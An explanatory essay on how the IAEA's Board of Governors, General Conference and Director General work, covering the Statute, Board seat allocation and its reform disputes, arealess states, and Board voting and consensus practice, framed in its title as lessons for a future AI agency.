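# How the IAEA's Board of Governors and Director General Work in Practice, and What an AI Agency Could Learn from Them

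## What the IAEA is and who governs it

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organization, based in Vienna, that promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It was established on 29 July 1957 and has 182 member states. The agency is part of the United Nations (UN) system but has its own founding treaty, the Statute, and its own governing organs. These are the Board of Governors (the Board), an executive body of 35 states that meets about five times a year; the General Conference, an annual meeting at which every member has one vote; and the Secretariat, the agency's staff under a Director General.

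People who want to design an international agency for artificial intelligence (AI) often start from the IAEA because it sends inspectors into sovereign states to check a technology that has both civilian and military uses. The IAEA has also operated for nearly seventy years, so designers can see how its rules worked when governments with opposed interests had to apply them.

Article II of the IAEA Statute sets two objectives, to spread the benefits of atomic energy and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that the agency's assistance does not further any military purpose. In practice, the agency inspects nuclear sites, sets safety standards for reactors and radiation, and gives practical help to poorer countries. That help has rarely involved nuclear power. It has mostly consisted of small projects using radioisotopes and radiation, according to *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*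 (1997) by David Fischer, who helped negotiate the Statute and then worked for the agency for more than two decades. The Toynbee Prize Foundation (2024), reviewing the historian Elisabeth Roehrlich's *Inspectors for Peace*, says the agency has a dual mandate to share nuclear technology while deterring weapon programmes. Many disputes among the members are about which half of that mandate should get more attention and money.

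### How the agency began

In 1946 the UN set up an Atomic Energy Commission, its first attempt to control nuclear energy. The commission's members argued for six years about how much access inspectors should have before it dissolved. On 8 December 1953, US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a more modest plan to the UN General Assembly, in a speech now known as "Atoms for Peace". The nuclear powers would hand over part of their fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) to a new agency, which would store and distribute it for peaceful use.

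The agency was meant to be a kind of bank for nuclear material. Fischer explains in *Looking back* that its chief purpose was to draw down US and Soviet stocks until neither side had enough for a surprise knock-out blow. By 1957, none of the four main tasks Eisenhower had in mind was likely to be achieved soon. The powers were far apart in how much material they pledged. The United States offered 5,000 kg of uranium-235, the Soviet Union 50 kg and the United Kingdom 20 kg.

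Negotiation of the Statute went ahead anyway. The United States wrote a first draft with seven other states and in August 1955 sent it to 84 governments, 40 of which commented. A group of twelve states reworked the text in Washington in early 1956. In *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, a history drawn from the IAEA's archives, Mayhew (2026) lists them as Australia, Belgium, Brazil, Canada, Czechoslovakia, France, India, Portugal, South Africa, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most were nuclear powers, uranium producers or states with advanced nuclear skills. Other states had to wait for the Conference on the Statute, which met in New York from 20 September to 26 October 1956. Mayhew counts 86 participating states, while Bechhoefer and Stein (1957), two Americans who had worked on the negotiations, count 82 in *Atoms for Peace*. Seventy states signed the Statute.

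The Statute took effect once 18 states had ratified it, including at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. The first General Conference met that October.

The bank never opened on the scale Eisenhower had imagined. The drafters had intended inspection mainly as a condition on the agency's own supplies, but it became the larger task after the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968. The treaty obliges every party without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspection of all its nuclear material. The IAEA thus became mainly an inspectorate, but it kept the governing bodies designed for a supplier.

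### The three organs and their powers

Articles V, VI and VII of the IAEA's Statute cover the General Conference, the Board of Governors and the staff. Most important decisions involve more than one of these three.

| Decision | Who prepares or proposes | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | Director General drafts, Board submits | General Conference approves it or sends it back |
| New member | Board recommends | General Conference |
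| Director General | Board appoints, for four years | General Conference approves |
| Safeguards agreement with a state | Secretariat negotiates | Board |
| Finding that a state is in breach | Inspectors report through the Director General | Board |
| Suspension of a member's rights | Board recommends | General Conference |
| Change to the Statute | Any member proposes, Board comments | General Conference, then two-thirds of members ratify |

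Recent admissions illustrate this sequence. The IAEA's *List of Member States* (2024) showed 180 members in November 2024. The General Conference approved the Maldives for membership in September 2025, and it joined that December after depositing its acceptance of the Statute. Timor-Leste's application came before the Board in November 2025, and the Australian delegate supported it in *Applications for membership of the Agency* (Fox, 2025). By November 2026, an IAEA treaty table (2026) no longer marked Timor-Leste as a non-member, which brings the total to 182.

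The Board has 35 members. The outgoing Board designates 13 states advanced in nuclear technology, and the General Conference elects the other 22. Each governor represents a government and votes on its instructions, so none serves as an independent expert. The Board chooses its own chair, writes its own rules of procedure and decides when to meet.

The General Conference meets for about a week each September. Its 70th session opened in Vienna on 14 September 2026, according to Global Issues' *IAEA chief underscores commitment to nuclear safety and verification* (2026). Besides exercising the powers in the table, the Conference considers the Board's annual report, approves agreements with other organizations and may discuss anything within the Statute's scope.

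Rafael Mariano Grossi of Argentina has been Director General since December 2019. Article VII calls the Director General the agency's "chief administrative officer" and places the post under the Board's authority and control. Under the same article, the Director General and staff may not take instructions from any government, and members promise not to try to influence them. In practice the post is more influential than its title suggests, because the Director General runs the staff, drafts the first version of the budget and sends the Board the inspectors' reports. Much of what the governors know about a state's nuclear programme therefore comes from the Secretariat. Fischer, who served under the first three Directors General, thought the Director General's personality had significantly affected the agency's authority.

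### Why the Board outweighs the General Conference

The General Conference includes every member and must approve the budget, but the Board acts first on nearly everything the Conference decides. The Conference cannot admit a state, suspend one or install a Director General unless the Board has proposed it. It can reject a budget but cannot rewrite it. Instead, it returns the estimates to the Board with recommendations, and the Board submits new ones.

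Article VI of the Statute also gives the Board general authority "to carry out the functions of the Agency", which covers whatever the text does not assign elsewhere, including safeguards agreements. The Conference has only the powers that the Statute lists, plus the right to decide questions that the Board refers to it. Article V lets the Conference approve reports to the UN, except reports that a state has broken its safeguards obligations.

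Bechhoefer and Stein record that the negotiators decided early to give the Board "preponderant authority", because a very few states would supply most of the agency's material, and those same states were writing the drafts. There were also practical arguments. The US negotiator, Morehead Patterson, said the whole membership could not handle day-to-day technical problems, and the British delegate added in 1956 that many decisions could not wait a year for the next Conference. The expected flow of material never came, but the practical arguments still hold, because an annual meeting of 182 delegations could not follow an inspection dispute from month to month.

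Other states objected from the beginning. In the twelve-nation talks, many participants wanted the General Conference to rank above the Board. India's delegate warned that industrial countries would dominate the Board and create "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" the world had known. The critics won some concessions as more states joined the negotiation. The 1955 draft had given the Board "complete authority" to carry out the agency's functions and determine its policies, but the final text dropped that wording.

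At the New York conference, Indonesia and Pakistan obtained two further powers for the General Conference. It could discuss any matter under the Statute and make recommendations on it, which passed by 76 votes to none with four abstentions, and it could decide matters referred by the Board, which passed by 63 to 1 with 14 abstentions. The sponsors had wanted the Conference to address its recommendations "to the members". The United Kingdom feared that the Conference would then instruct individual states in ways that conflicted with the Board's arrangements, and proposed the narrower phrase "to the membership". Mexico replied that the provision would lose any practical value if this confined the Conference to addressing the members as a whole. The sponsors accepted the British wording, but Bechhoefer and Stein thought the record left it unclear whether the Conference could still single out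 one state.

The disagreement still shows in how people describe the General Conference and the Board of Governors. The IAEA calls them its two policy-making bodies and does not rank them. The Maldives Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Maldives secures unanimous endorsement to join the International Atomic Energy Agency*, calls the General Conference the agency's "highest policymaking body". That is hard to reconcile with how the Statute divides decisions between the two, but it is a natural view for a small state that may wait many years for a seat on the Board.

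### Safeguards, and how a finding reaches the Board

Safeguards are the accounting, inspections and monitoring the IAEA uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. They resemble a financial audit. A state declares what nuclear material it has and where, keeps records of every movement and reports changes to the agency. Inspectors then visit, compare the records with what they can count and measure, and leave seals and cameras in place between visits. If material is missing, or turns up where the state declared none, they ask for an explanation.

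The legal basis for safeguards is an agreement between the IAEA and each state. Membership is a separate commitment, so a state can accept safeguards without joining the agency. Timor-Leste brought its main safeguards agreement into force in 2024, two years before it became a member. At the end of 2024, all but four of the 188 states without nuclear weapons had a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Of the 184 that did, 137 had also accepted the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access.

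Under Article XII of the Statute, inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. If the Board finds a breach, it calls on the state to correct it at once and reports it to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state does not correct the breach within a reasonable time, the Board may cut off the agency's assistance and ask for the return of material and equipment, and the General Conference may suspend the state's rights as a member.

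These penalties suited an agency meant to act as a bank for nuclear material. Withdrawing supplies hurts a state that depends on them but has little effect on one that has built its own programme. Stronger pressure has to come from the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions unless one of its five permanent members vetoes them.

The governors choose when to take each step between an inspector's report and a referral to the Security Council, even though the Statute uses the word "shall" for most of those steps. In the current case of Iran, the Board found non-compliance on 12 June 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. After Israeli and US strikes on its nuclear sites that month, Iran suspended cooperation and kept inspectors away from the bombed facilities. In June 2026 the Board demanded access but did not yet refer the case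 to the Security Council, as the Associated Press reported in *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation and access to nuclear sites* (2026).

The IAEA then reported on 1 September 2026 that it could not verify the status of those facilities or the material in them. Eight days later the Board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Council, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The referral came nearly fifteen months after the finding. Throughout, the Secretariat reported what it could and could not verify and left the legal and political conclusion to the governments on the Board.

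### How states line up

The September vote also shows the main alignments among the members. The United States, France, Germany and the United Kingdom issued a joint statement supporting the resolution, and other European states, Canada, Australia and Japan usually support them on inspections. Russia, China and Niger voted against the resolution, and Russia and China joined Iran in a statement that the referral had no legal basis. The Arms Control Association judged Security Council action unlikely because Russia and China can veto it.

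Russia and the United States have sometimes been on the same side. At the 1956 conference, both urged the other delegations not to change the article on the Board, and the main division was between states that had nuclear technology and states that wanted it. By 1961 the Soviet Union was complaining that the Western powers and their allies had an "automatic voting majority" on the Board. After 1963 the two countries found a common interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, and Fischer credits their cooperation with keeping Cold War quarrels out of the agency's meetings.

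Developing countries work mainly through two overlapping groups. The Group of 77, formed at the UN in 1964, now has well over 100 member states. It negotiates on economic matters, and in Vienna it speaks mostly about technical assistance and the budget. The Non-Aligned Movement was formed in 1961 by states that wanted to stay outside both Cold War blocs. It takes positions on safeguards and political disputes, and tends to defend the right to peaceful nuclear technology and resist new inspection duties.

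Neither group reliably votes as a bloc. On the 2025–2026 Board, the United States, Canada, Australia, Japan and eleven European states held 15 seats, Russia and China held two, and members of the Group of 77 held the other 18. Those 18 would have been a bare majority had they voted together, but they split over Iran. Even if all 15 Western and allied governors voted yes, at least eight of the 23 votes in favour must have come from the Group of 77.

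## Filling the seats on the Board

The outcome of a Board vote depends on which states hold the 35 seats, and states get seats in two ways. The outgoing Board designates 13 members each June, and the General Conference elects half of the other 22 each September.

### The formula in Article VI

Article VI of the IAEA's Statute divides the members among eight areas: North America, Latin America, Western Europe, Eastern Europe, Africa, the Middle East and South Asia, South East Asia and the Pacific, and the Far East. It fills the seats as follows:

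- The outgoing Board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy". That technology includes producing source materials, which are mainly natural uranium and thorium.
- The outgoing Board also designates the most advanced member in each area where none of those ten lies.
- The General Conference elects 20 members by area: five from Latin America, four from Western Europe, four from Africa, three from Eastern Europe, two from the Middle East and South Asia, one from South East Asia and the Pacific, and one from the Far East.
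- The Conference fills one more seat from the Far East, South East Asia and the Pacific, or the Middle East and South Asia.
- The Conference fills the last seat from Africa, the Middle East and South Asia, or South East Asia and the Pacific.

Diplomats call these last two "floating" seats, because they can move from one area to another. North America has no elected seats at all.

The number of designated seats, currently 13, depends on how many of the eight areas the ten most advanced states cover, and the text does not specify it. Those states now appear to lie in five areas, so the Board adds one member for each of the other three. There would be only ten designated seats if the ten states covered all eight areas, and 17 if they all lay in one.

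The Board must designate members at least sixty days before the General Conference opens. Designated members serve for one year and can return every year. Elected members serve for two years, and the Conference cannot re-elect them "in the same category" for the next term. Before the election, each area group normally decides among its members whose turn it is.

### Who sits on the 2026–27 Board

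The Board made its latest designations at its 8–12 June 2026 meeting. In *EU Statement on Agenda item 8* (2026), the European Union accepted that the decision followed Article VI but called it unacceptable that Russia held a designated seat and continued to violate Ukraine's sovereignty. On 17 September, the General Conference elected 11 more members, whom the Chinese business news outlet Yicai lists in *国际原子能机构新增11个理事会成员国* (2026). They joined the 11 that the IAEA had announced a year earlier.

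| Area | Designated for 2026–27 | Elected until 2027 | Elected until 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | Canada, United States | | |
| Latin America | Argentina | Chile, Peru | Brazil, Honduras, Mexico |
| Western Europe | France, Germany, Italy, United Kingdom | Belgium, Portugal | Greece, Sweden |
| Eastern Europe | Russia | Lithuania, Romania | Slovakia |
| Africa | South Africa | Niger, Togo | Angola, Nigeria |
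| Middle East and South Asia | India | Jordan, Saudi Arabia | Kuwait |
| South East Asia and the Pacific | Australia | | Malaysia, New Zealand |
| Far East | China, Japan | Philippines | |

The Middle East and South Asia has three elected members, one more than its fixed share, so it holds one of the two floating seats. South East Asia and the Pacific holds the other. Africa had that seat until September 2026, when its elected members fell from five to four.

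The agency does not say which designated members count among the ten most advanced and which represent an area. Mayhew notes that the Board drew this distinction only for its first election, in 1957. Argentina, South Africa and Australia most likely represent their areas, since no other current designated member comes from Latin America, Africa, or South East Asia and the Pacific.

### How the Board decides who is "most advanced"

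During the 1956 negotiations, Egypt argued that countries claiming superiority in atomic energy should have to prove it, but the Statute sets no test for how advanced a country's nuclear technology is. The outgoing Board decides which countries qualify, and 13 of its 35 members are states whose own seats are up for renewal.

Several governments have proposed more exact criteria. In 1969 Belgium wanted to count installed nuclear power capacity and activity in the fuel cycle, the chain of steps from mining uranium to handling spent fuel. In 1982 Spain proposed giving designated seats to the states with the greatest generating capacity, using figures the agency had verified. Spain's formula also tied the number of seats to the number of IAEA members, so the Board would have grown automatically to about 43.

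In 1987 the General Conference set up a working group on Article VI, chaired by Brazil. The group met nine times and tested six ways of sharing out seats: by the number of states in each area, population, nuclear power, research capability, production of source material, and financial contribution. In its 1988 report, the group concluded that the tests showed "the futility of adopting any single factor". The only practical result was that states outside the Board could attend two of its committees, on technical assistance and on the budget.

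The Board tried again in June 1995 with an expert group led by two successive Japanese ambassadors. The IAEA's *Article VI of the Statute* (1997) reproduces the group's long table of indicators, which had seven headings: reactors, the fuel cycle, safety, research, uses of radiation in fields such as medicine and farming, international cooperation, and non-proliferation. The experts marked how well each indicator could be measured. The number of power reactors was easy to count. Whether a state had an effective and independent regulator could be answered with a yes or no, or with some kind of grade. They thought a state's "commitment to universal nuclear disarmament" would be difficult to measure. They also disagreed about whether to include money paid to the agency or a state's non-proliferation record.

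Most participants could accept the list of indicators, but they could not agree how much each should count. The weights mattered because different indicators favour different countries. Total generating capacity favours large states, capacity per head favours small states with several reactors, and uranium output favours mining countries that have no reactors. Governments could therefore work out whether any proposed set of weights favoured them. In 1997 the Board's chair wrote that agreement on weights was perhaps not even possible, and proposed using the indicators as loose guidelines. That proposal also failed, because the chair had tied it to a wider package on Board reform that the members did not adopt.

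In practice the Board mostly repeats the previous year's list. Eleven of the 13 states in the IAEA's *Election of Members of the Board of Governors* (2025) kept their designated seats in 2026, while Argentina and Italy replaced Brazil and the Netherlands. Of the ten states that the first Board recognized as most advanced in 1957, all but Brazil hold designated seats today, if Russia counts as the Soviet Union's successor. South Africa, however, lost its seat for part of the time since 1957.

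Changes among the last few countries on the list of designated members look more like turn-taking than new assessments of who is most advanced in nuclear technology. Argentina won an elected seat in September 2024 (IAEA, 2024), while Brazil held a designated one. In 2026 they swapped, with Argentina designated and Brazil elected. Because the ban on re-election applies only within the same category, both can stay on the Board.

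One of Western Europe's designated seats has changed hands every year. Italy holds it now and the Netherlands held it in 2025–26. Belgium must have held it in 2024–25, because it sat on the Board that year and then won an elected seat in September 2025. The re-election ban would have prevented that if its earlier seat had also been an elected one. Changes in which country was most advanced in nuclear technology probably don't explain three holders in three years.

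### The argument over designated seats

Supporters of designated seats originally justified them by what their holders would contribute. Belgium, then a large uranium producer through its colony in the Congo, told the drafters in 1956 that without the producers "there would be no Agency". After the plan for a bank of nuclear material faded, supporters emphasized expertise and continuity more. In 1969 Italy said the Statute's original philosophy realistically combined geography with the need for the most advanced states to take part "directly and continuously". The United States argued in 1977 that a state's technology and its financial support for the agency should count alongside geography.

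Critics objected to ranking members. Burma feared a "monopoly" on the Board, and Denmark feared "a new division of nations into groups of unequal status". In the same debate, India warned of a "colonial situation". India then received a designated seat on the first Board as the most advanced state in South Asia, and in 1969 its delegate welcomed Italy's account of why such seats existed. The Philippines, which did not hold a designated seat on any of the Boards whose membership Mayhew lists, still argued in 1988 that an organization open to all states could not justify different classes of member.

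The expertise argument is weaker than it was in 1957, because governors follow instructions and get most of their technical information from the Secretariat. Continuity is a better argument because inspection disputes often last much longer than an elected member's two years, and a standing delegation remembers what a state promised the Board several years earlier. But the need for continuity would justify long terms for some members under almost any selection method, and does not explain why the same governments should keep them for seventy years.

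Other states wait a long time between terms. In 1977 Pakistan calculated that members from Africa and from the Middle East and South Asia waited more than nine years on average, against less than six years elsewhere. The IAEA now has 182 members. Of these, 13 are designated, and Mayhew counts another 12 that cannot stand for election because they have no area group. The remaining 157 compete for 11 seats a year, an average of one term each about every 14 years. The wait also varies by area. Western Europe has eight seats in 2026–27 and Africa has five, although Africa already had more member states in 1997 (27 to Western Europe's 23, on the Board chair's draft list).

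### How the Board grew from 23 seats to 35

Members have enlarged the Board three times. Each change to Article VI needed a two-thirds majority of those present and voting at the General Conference before the members could ratify it.

| In force | Designated seats | Elected seats | Total | IAEA members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 13 | 10 | 23 | 60 |
| 1963 | 13 | 12 | 25 | 75 |
| 1973 | 12 | 22 | 34 | 103 |
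| 1990 | 13 | 22 | 35 | 182 in 2026 |
| Adopted 1999, not in force | 18 | 25 | 43 | |

The early expansions gave most of the new seats to elected members, so the share of seats held by designated members fell from more than half in 1957 to 37 percent now. Although the Board has grown, it includes a smaller share of the IAEA's members than it once did, down from 38 percent in 1957 to a third in 1973 and 19 percent in 2026.

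#### 1961: an unwritten promise fails

The first enlargement began after an informal understanding about Board seats broke down. The 1957 formula gave elected members ten seats, three of them floating. According to South Africa, the states that drafted the Statute had agreed informally that Latin America would get two of the floating seats and that Africa and the Middle East, then a single area, would get one. Nobody wrote this down, and some governments said they had never agreed to it. At the first election, the floating seats went to Guatemala, Peru and Turkey, and Morocco lost.

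In 1961 the Soviet Union argued for a complete redesign that would give socialist, capitalist and neutral countries a third of the seats each, but it made no formal proposal. Iraq and Mexico suggested amending the Statute to add two elected seats and guarantee three seats to Latin America and three to Africa and the Middle East combined. The General Conference approved the amendment by acclamation. At the same session it again failed to elect an African candidate, which India's governor called "somewhat amazing, to put it mildly". The Board invited Ghana and Tunisia to attend without a vote, which some governors described as second-class membership. The amendment took effect in February 1963, and the Conference elected Congo and Morocco that year.

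#### 1970: a vote without consensus

The next enlargement followed the NPT, which brought extra inspection work. By February 1970, a committee of the whole Board had eight rival proposals, which differed on the size of the Board, the boundaries of the areas and how to choose designated members. During the talks, the United States acknowledged that the Board already had "11 de facto permanent members".

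The main contest was between a Western-backed plan, developed from an Italian proposal, and a Soviet plan for a smaller Board, which Moscow said would give developing countries more weight. Czechoslovakia complained that the Western-backed plan favoured Western Europe. The Board sent five proposals to the General Conference without recommending any of them, although 20 of the 23 governors who submitted comments preferred the Western-backed plan.

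A determined minority opposed that plan, but the members were willing to vote on it, and the Conference adopted it by 54 votes to 9, with 13 abstentions. The plan added ten elected seats, made Africa a separate area and combined the Middle East with South Asia. It also abolished three designated seats that the Statute had reserved for a supplier of technical assistance and for secondary producers of source material. The amendment took effect in June 1973.

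#### 1984: a seat for China

China joined the agency in 1984. The Board agreed "unanimously and even without any discussion" to recommend raising the number of most advanced members from nine to ten, and the General Conference approved the change the same year. China took a designated seat at once, although the amendment did not formally take effect until 1990.

Members from Africa, the Middle East and South Asia had by then been asking for more elected seats since 1977. They first asked for five, then cut the request to two in 1978, but still didn't win consensus. The General Conference asked for further consultations year after year. Senegal pointed out that nobody had required unanimity in 1970, but the members kept seeking it. China's seat was easier to agree on because no area group lost anything by it and it brought in a nuclear power that nobody wanted to leave outside. More elected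 seats would have changed the balance of votes. Belgium said openly in 1985 that no reform had a chance unless it preserved the "blocking third", enough votes to stop a decision that requires a two-thirds majority.

The United States also objected to a larger Board on practical grounds. In a paper for a working group in 1986–87, it predicted that consensus would become harder to reach, costs would rise, and the Board might turn from an executive body into a legislative one. Italy and four other Western European states replied that more medium-sized countries wanted responsibility and that enlargement would ease the pressure on the Board's chair. The Board did not grow, so neither side's prediction was tested.

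### The 1999 amendment and its two conditions

On 1 October 1999 the General Conference approved a Board of 43, with 18 designated and 25 elected seats. This was a concession to the developing countries' campaign, but it also served the advanced states, because five of the eight new seats would be designated, raising the designated share from 37 to 42 percent.

The amendment has still not taken effect. Before it can, two-thirds of all members must accept it, as with any change to the Statute. The Board must also adopt a list placing every member in one of the eight areas, and the General Conference must confirm that list, in each case by 90 percent of those present and voting.

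#### Why the list needs 90 percent

The dispute over the list was mainly about Israel, which belongs to no area group. The Statute names the areas but does not assign states to them, and no group has to admit an applicant. At the 1996 General Conference, the president read out an agreed statement that the sovereign equality of members required every state to belong to an area. Iran and Pakistan objected that this was in substance an Israeli proposal. Morocco defended the statement. It recalled that the African Group had kept South Africa out during apartheid and welcomed it back afterwards, and it recommended that example to Israel.

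The Board's chair went further in 1997 and proposed a list based on geography, which placed Israel in the Middle East and South Asia area. The chair said the list was purely for elections. In July 1998 Kuwait replied to a later Japanese proposal for enlarging the Board, speaking for the Arab Group, the agency's Arab members. It said the group could accept any solution that did not place Israel in the Middle East and South Asia before "a just, comprehensive and permanent peace in the Middle East". The group also wanted each area to decide which states to admit.

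In June 1999 Slovenia, which then chaired the Board, resolved the impasse by amending the draft. It raised the majority needed to approve the list from two-thirds to 90 percent and required any later change to have consensus within the areas it affected. Mayhew considers these in substance the guarantees that the Arab Group had sought.

The numbers support that reading. The 1997 draft list contained 125 states, 15 of them Arab, so 13 votes against would have defeated it if everyone voted. With 182 members, it would take 19 votes, and on the Board of 35 it takes four. The Arab Group could therefore support a larger Board in 1999 without giving up control over where Israel was placed, but other members gained the same power to block the list for their own reasons.

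#### Why the target for acceptances recedes

In June 2025 the IAEA (2025) counted 68 acceptances of the amendment, 52 short of the 120 required, which was two-thirds of its 180 members. Two more states have joined since, raising the requirement to 122.

The amendment needs acceptance by two-thirds of members, so each new member raises the requirement as soon as it joins, but helps to meet it only if it separately accepts the amendment. Growth in membership therefore widens the gap unless at least two in every three new members accept. The requirement was 96 in 2007, and the IAEA put it at 116 in 2021. By 2025 it had reached 120, an average rise of four every three years since 2007. Acceptances rose from 60 in 2017 to 68 in 2025, an average of one a year.

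The number of acceptances needed can rise only so far, because few states remain outside the agency. It would be 130 if every UN member and the Holy See belonged. Reaching that from 68 would take 62 years at one acceptance a year, or 31 years at two a year, the rate between 2023 and 2025. By comparison, the 1961 amendment took 16 months.

The General Conference still asks members to accept the amendment "as soon as possible", a phrase used in the IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2023) and in many earlier decisions. Some members have lost interest in the amendment. Since 2015 Iran has attacked the "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership" of advanced states and wanted a more basic overhaul, while the United States has defended the 1999 amendment as the proper way to change the Board. States that want the list have reason to finish the existing deal, since reopening it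 could mean another two decades of talks.

### States without an area

An arealess state is a full member that no area group has admitted. It can speak and vote at the General Conference, but it cannot stand for an elected seat. The ten most advanced members do not have to come from any particular area, so the text of Article VI might allow the Board to designate an arealess state. The Board's chair assumed otherwise in 1997, writing that a state outside every area could not serve on the Board at all.

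Most states that belong to no area have nothing to do with the Arab–Israeli conflict, although Israel is the best-known case. In 2023 Kazakhstan circulated a list of 17 such states. Seven were in South East Asia and the Pacific, including Fiji, Papua New Guinea and Samoa, and others were in Central Asia. An area's existing members have a reason to hesitate over applicants, because each admission means more states waiting for the same number of seats.

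Kazakhstan, which led the campaign for change, told the General Conference in 2021 that it had been trying to join a group for 30 years. In September 2023 the Conference adopted a resolution on restoring the sovereign equality of members, by 99 votes to 2 with 16 abstentions. The resolution could not order any group to admit a state, but it encouraged the groups to show "appropriate flexibility" and endorsed a Group of Friends of Arealess States to work on the missing list.

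The Friends group then made two proposals, neither of which won enough support. In November 2024, under Argentina's chairmanship, it suggested that a regional group that had not answered an application should give up one nomination, once, so that a state with no area could take the seat. Under Slovenia's chairmanship, it proposed assigning each of the 17 states to an area, with Israel in Western Europe and Kazakhstan in Eastern Europe.

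Just before the 2025 General Conference, Kazakhstan nominated itself for the Far East's elected seat, although the Philippines was next in line for it. The nomination threatened the usual practice of agreeing on candidates within each group. A contested election would have put the question to the whole membership, and 99 states had recently voted for flexibility. Some delegations feared that the dispute would dominate the session.

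After negotiations on the plenary floor, the parties agreed that the Far East group would admit Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan unless a member objected before the Board's November meeting. Kazakhstan reportedly asked for a separate decision on its own name, possibly so that any state wishing to keep it out would have to do so openly. The Philippines took the seat, and the group later admitted Kazakhstan. The 1997 draft list had put Kazakhstan in the Middle East and South Asia, and the Friends' proposal had put it in Eastern Europe, but it ended up in the Far East because that group would take it.

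Twelve states still had no area in September 2026, and most of them had not accepted the 1999 amendment that would require them to be placed in one. Mayhew asked several governments whether even a draft of the required list existed. Some replied that just having a draft would be too politically sensitive, while others said there were several drafts.

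## How the Board reaches a decision

The Board of Governors can adopt a text by consensus, meaning that no member objects, or by vote. Either way, governments do most of the work before the meeting opens.

### From a proposal to a decision

The Director General draws up the provisional agenda in consultation with the Board's Chair. Under the IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors*, which date in their present form from 1989 and are still officially provisional, the agenda must include any item that an IAEA member requests, even if that member has no seat on the Board. The member must attach an explanatory memorandum and, if possible, a draft resolution. Governors receive the agenda and supporting papers at least 72 hours before the meeting, or 45 days before for especially important documents such as the draft budget. The Board adopts the agenda at the start of the meeting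 and may delete or defer items, so a majority can refuse to discuss something a member has proposed.

A proposal's subject often determines when the Board considers it. Kim Fyhr, a lawyer at Finland's mission in Vienna, sets out the Board's calendar in *Steering the Atoms for Peace and Development* (2024). The March meeting concentrates on nuclear safety, the June meeting on safeguards and the November meeting on technical cooperation. In September the Board holds a general meeting before the General Conference and a short organizational one after it. In urgent cases the Chair, the Director General or any single Board member can have an extra meeting called.

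The governments that sponsor a resolution write the draft and show it to others whose support they want. The text normally has to reach all governors by the day before the meeting, but the Chair may allow amendments on the day itself. If the proposal would cost the agency money, the Director General must report on the cost before the Board votes.

The governors elect a Chair from among themselves for one year. The Chair consults the members to see whether they can agree. Ghana held the post in 2024–25, and its ambassador took over in January 2025 without having attended a Board session. In a farewell speech published by the Ghana Embassy (2025), the ambassador said colleagues had helped resolve several contentious issues before sessions began, some only seconds before. The ambassador also thanked the Group of 77, the European Union and the regional groups. A Chair can consult a handful of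 group coordinators much more easily than 34 other governors.

Fyhr explains that groups also speak first in the debate, followed by individual Board members and then by IAEA members without a seat. A group that wants to make a joint statement must first agree on it, so part of the bargaining happens inside the groups. This bargaining does not settle every disagreement, and the Board found Iran in non-compliance by a vote, during Ghana's term.

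If nobody objects to the final text, the Chair declares it adopted. Otherwise the governors vote by a show of hands, or by roll-call if one of them asks for it. After a roll-call, the record then lists how each member voted. Before the vote on the whole text, a governor may propose amendments or ask for a separate vote on particular paragraphs. The Board votes first on the amendment furthest from the original. A governor who thinks the Board has no authority to adopt the text can ask for a vote on that point before anything else.

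The Chair rules on procedural disputes, but any governor can appeal, and the Board can overturn the ruling by a vote. According to Fyhr, Chairs often rely on precedent, although precedents have no clear legal status on the Board.

Governors may explain their votes before or after voting, unless they sponsored the proposal. These explanations let a government qualify its position. For example, when the United States opposed a resolution in March 2026 on attacks against Ukraine's power grid, it told the Board that it still supported the IAEA's work in Ukraine but considered the text unnecessary and unhelpful to peace (Murphy, 2026, *US opposes IAEA board resolution condemning attacks on Ukraine’s power grid*).

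### Quorum and majorities

Article VI of the IAEA Statute gives each Board member one vote, and no member has a veto. The Statute and the rules of procedure set these thresholds:

| Question | Requirement | With 35 governors |
|---|---|---|
| Can the Board meet? | Two-thirds of all governors | 24 present |
| Most decisions, including non-compliance findings and referrals | More yes votes than no votes | 18 yes votes if everyone votes |
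| Amount of the budget, appointment of the Director General, changes to the rules of procedure | At least two yes votes for each no vote | 24 yes votes if everyone votes |

The majorities apply to members "present and voting", which the IAEA rules define as governors who cast a valid yes or no vote. Governors who abstain count as not voting, so abstentions reduce the number of yes votes a proposal needs under both the simple and two-thirds majority rules. A tied vote defeats the proposal.

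The Board can also decide, by a simple majority, that another category of question requires a two-thirds majority. Opponents of a resolution would not need this rule to block it, because the majority required to raise the threshold would be enough to reject the resolution.

After adopting or rejecting a proposal, the Board cannot reconsider it for four months unless two-thirds of those voting agree. After four months, any member can have the question put back on the agenda. The rule stops the losing side from demanding a new vote at the next meeting because one or two governments have changed their minds.

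### The "spirit of Vienna"

Consensus on the Board is a habit of negotiating until nobody objects, which diplomats call the "spirit of Vienna". Neither the Statute's article on the Board nor the Board's voting rules mention it. The clearest case is the budget, which members by custom agree on without a vote, although the Statute requires a two-thirds majority for its amount.

Consensus gives a decision more authority because a government that dislikes it cannot easily dismiss it as the work of a hostile bloc. Iran Watch's *Outcome of the Board of Governors' Consideration of the Implementation of Safeguards* reproduces a statement about an earlier Board decision that strongly deplored Iran's breaches. The speaker called it a good day for multilateralism because the international community had decided "to stand as one".

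The habit of seeking consensus also protects small states. In a vote, Togo has one of 35 votes, and sponsors with enough support can ignore it. If the other members want consensus, an objection from Togo holds up the text until they change it or persuade Togo to give way. This protection lasts only while the others are willing to keep negotiating, since any of them can ask for a vote instead.

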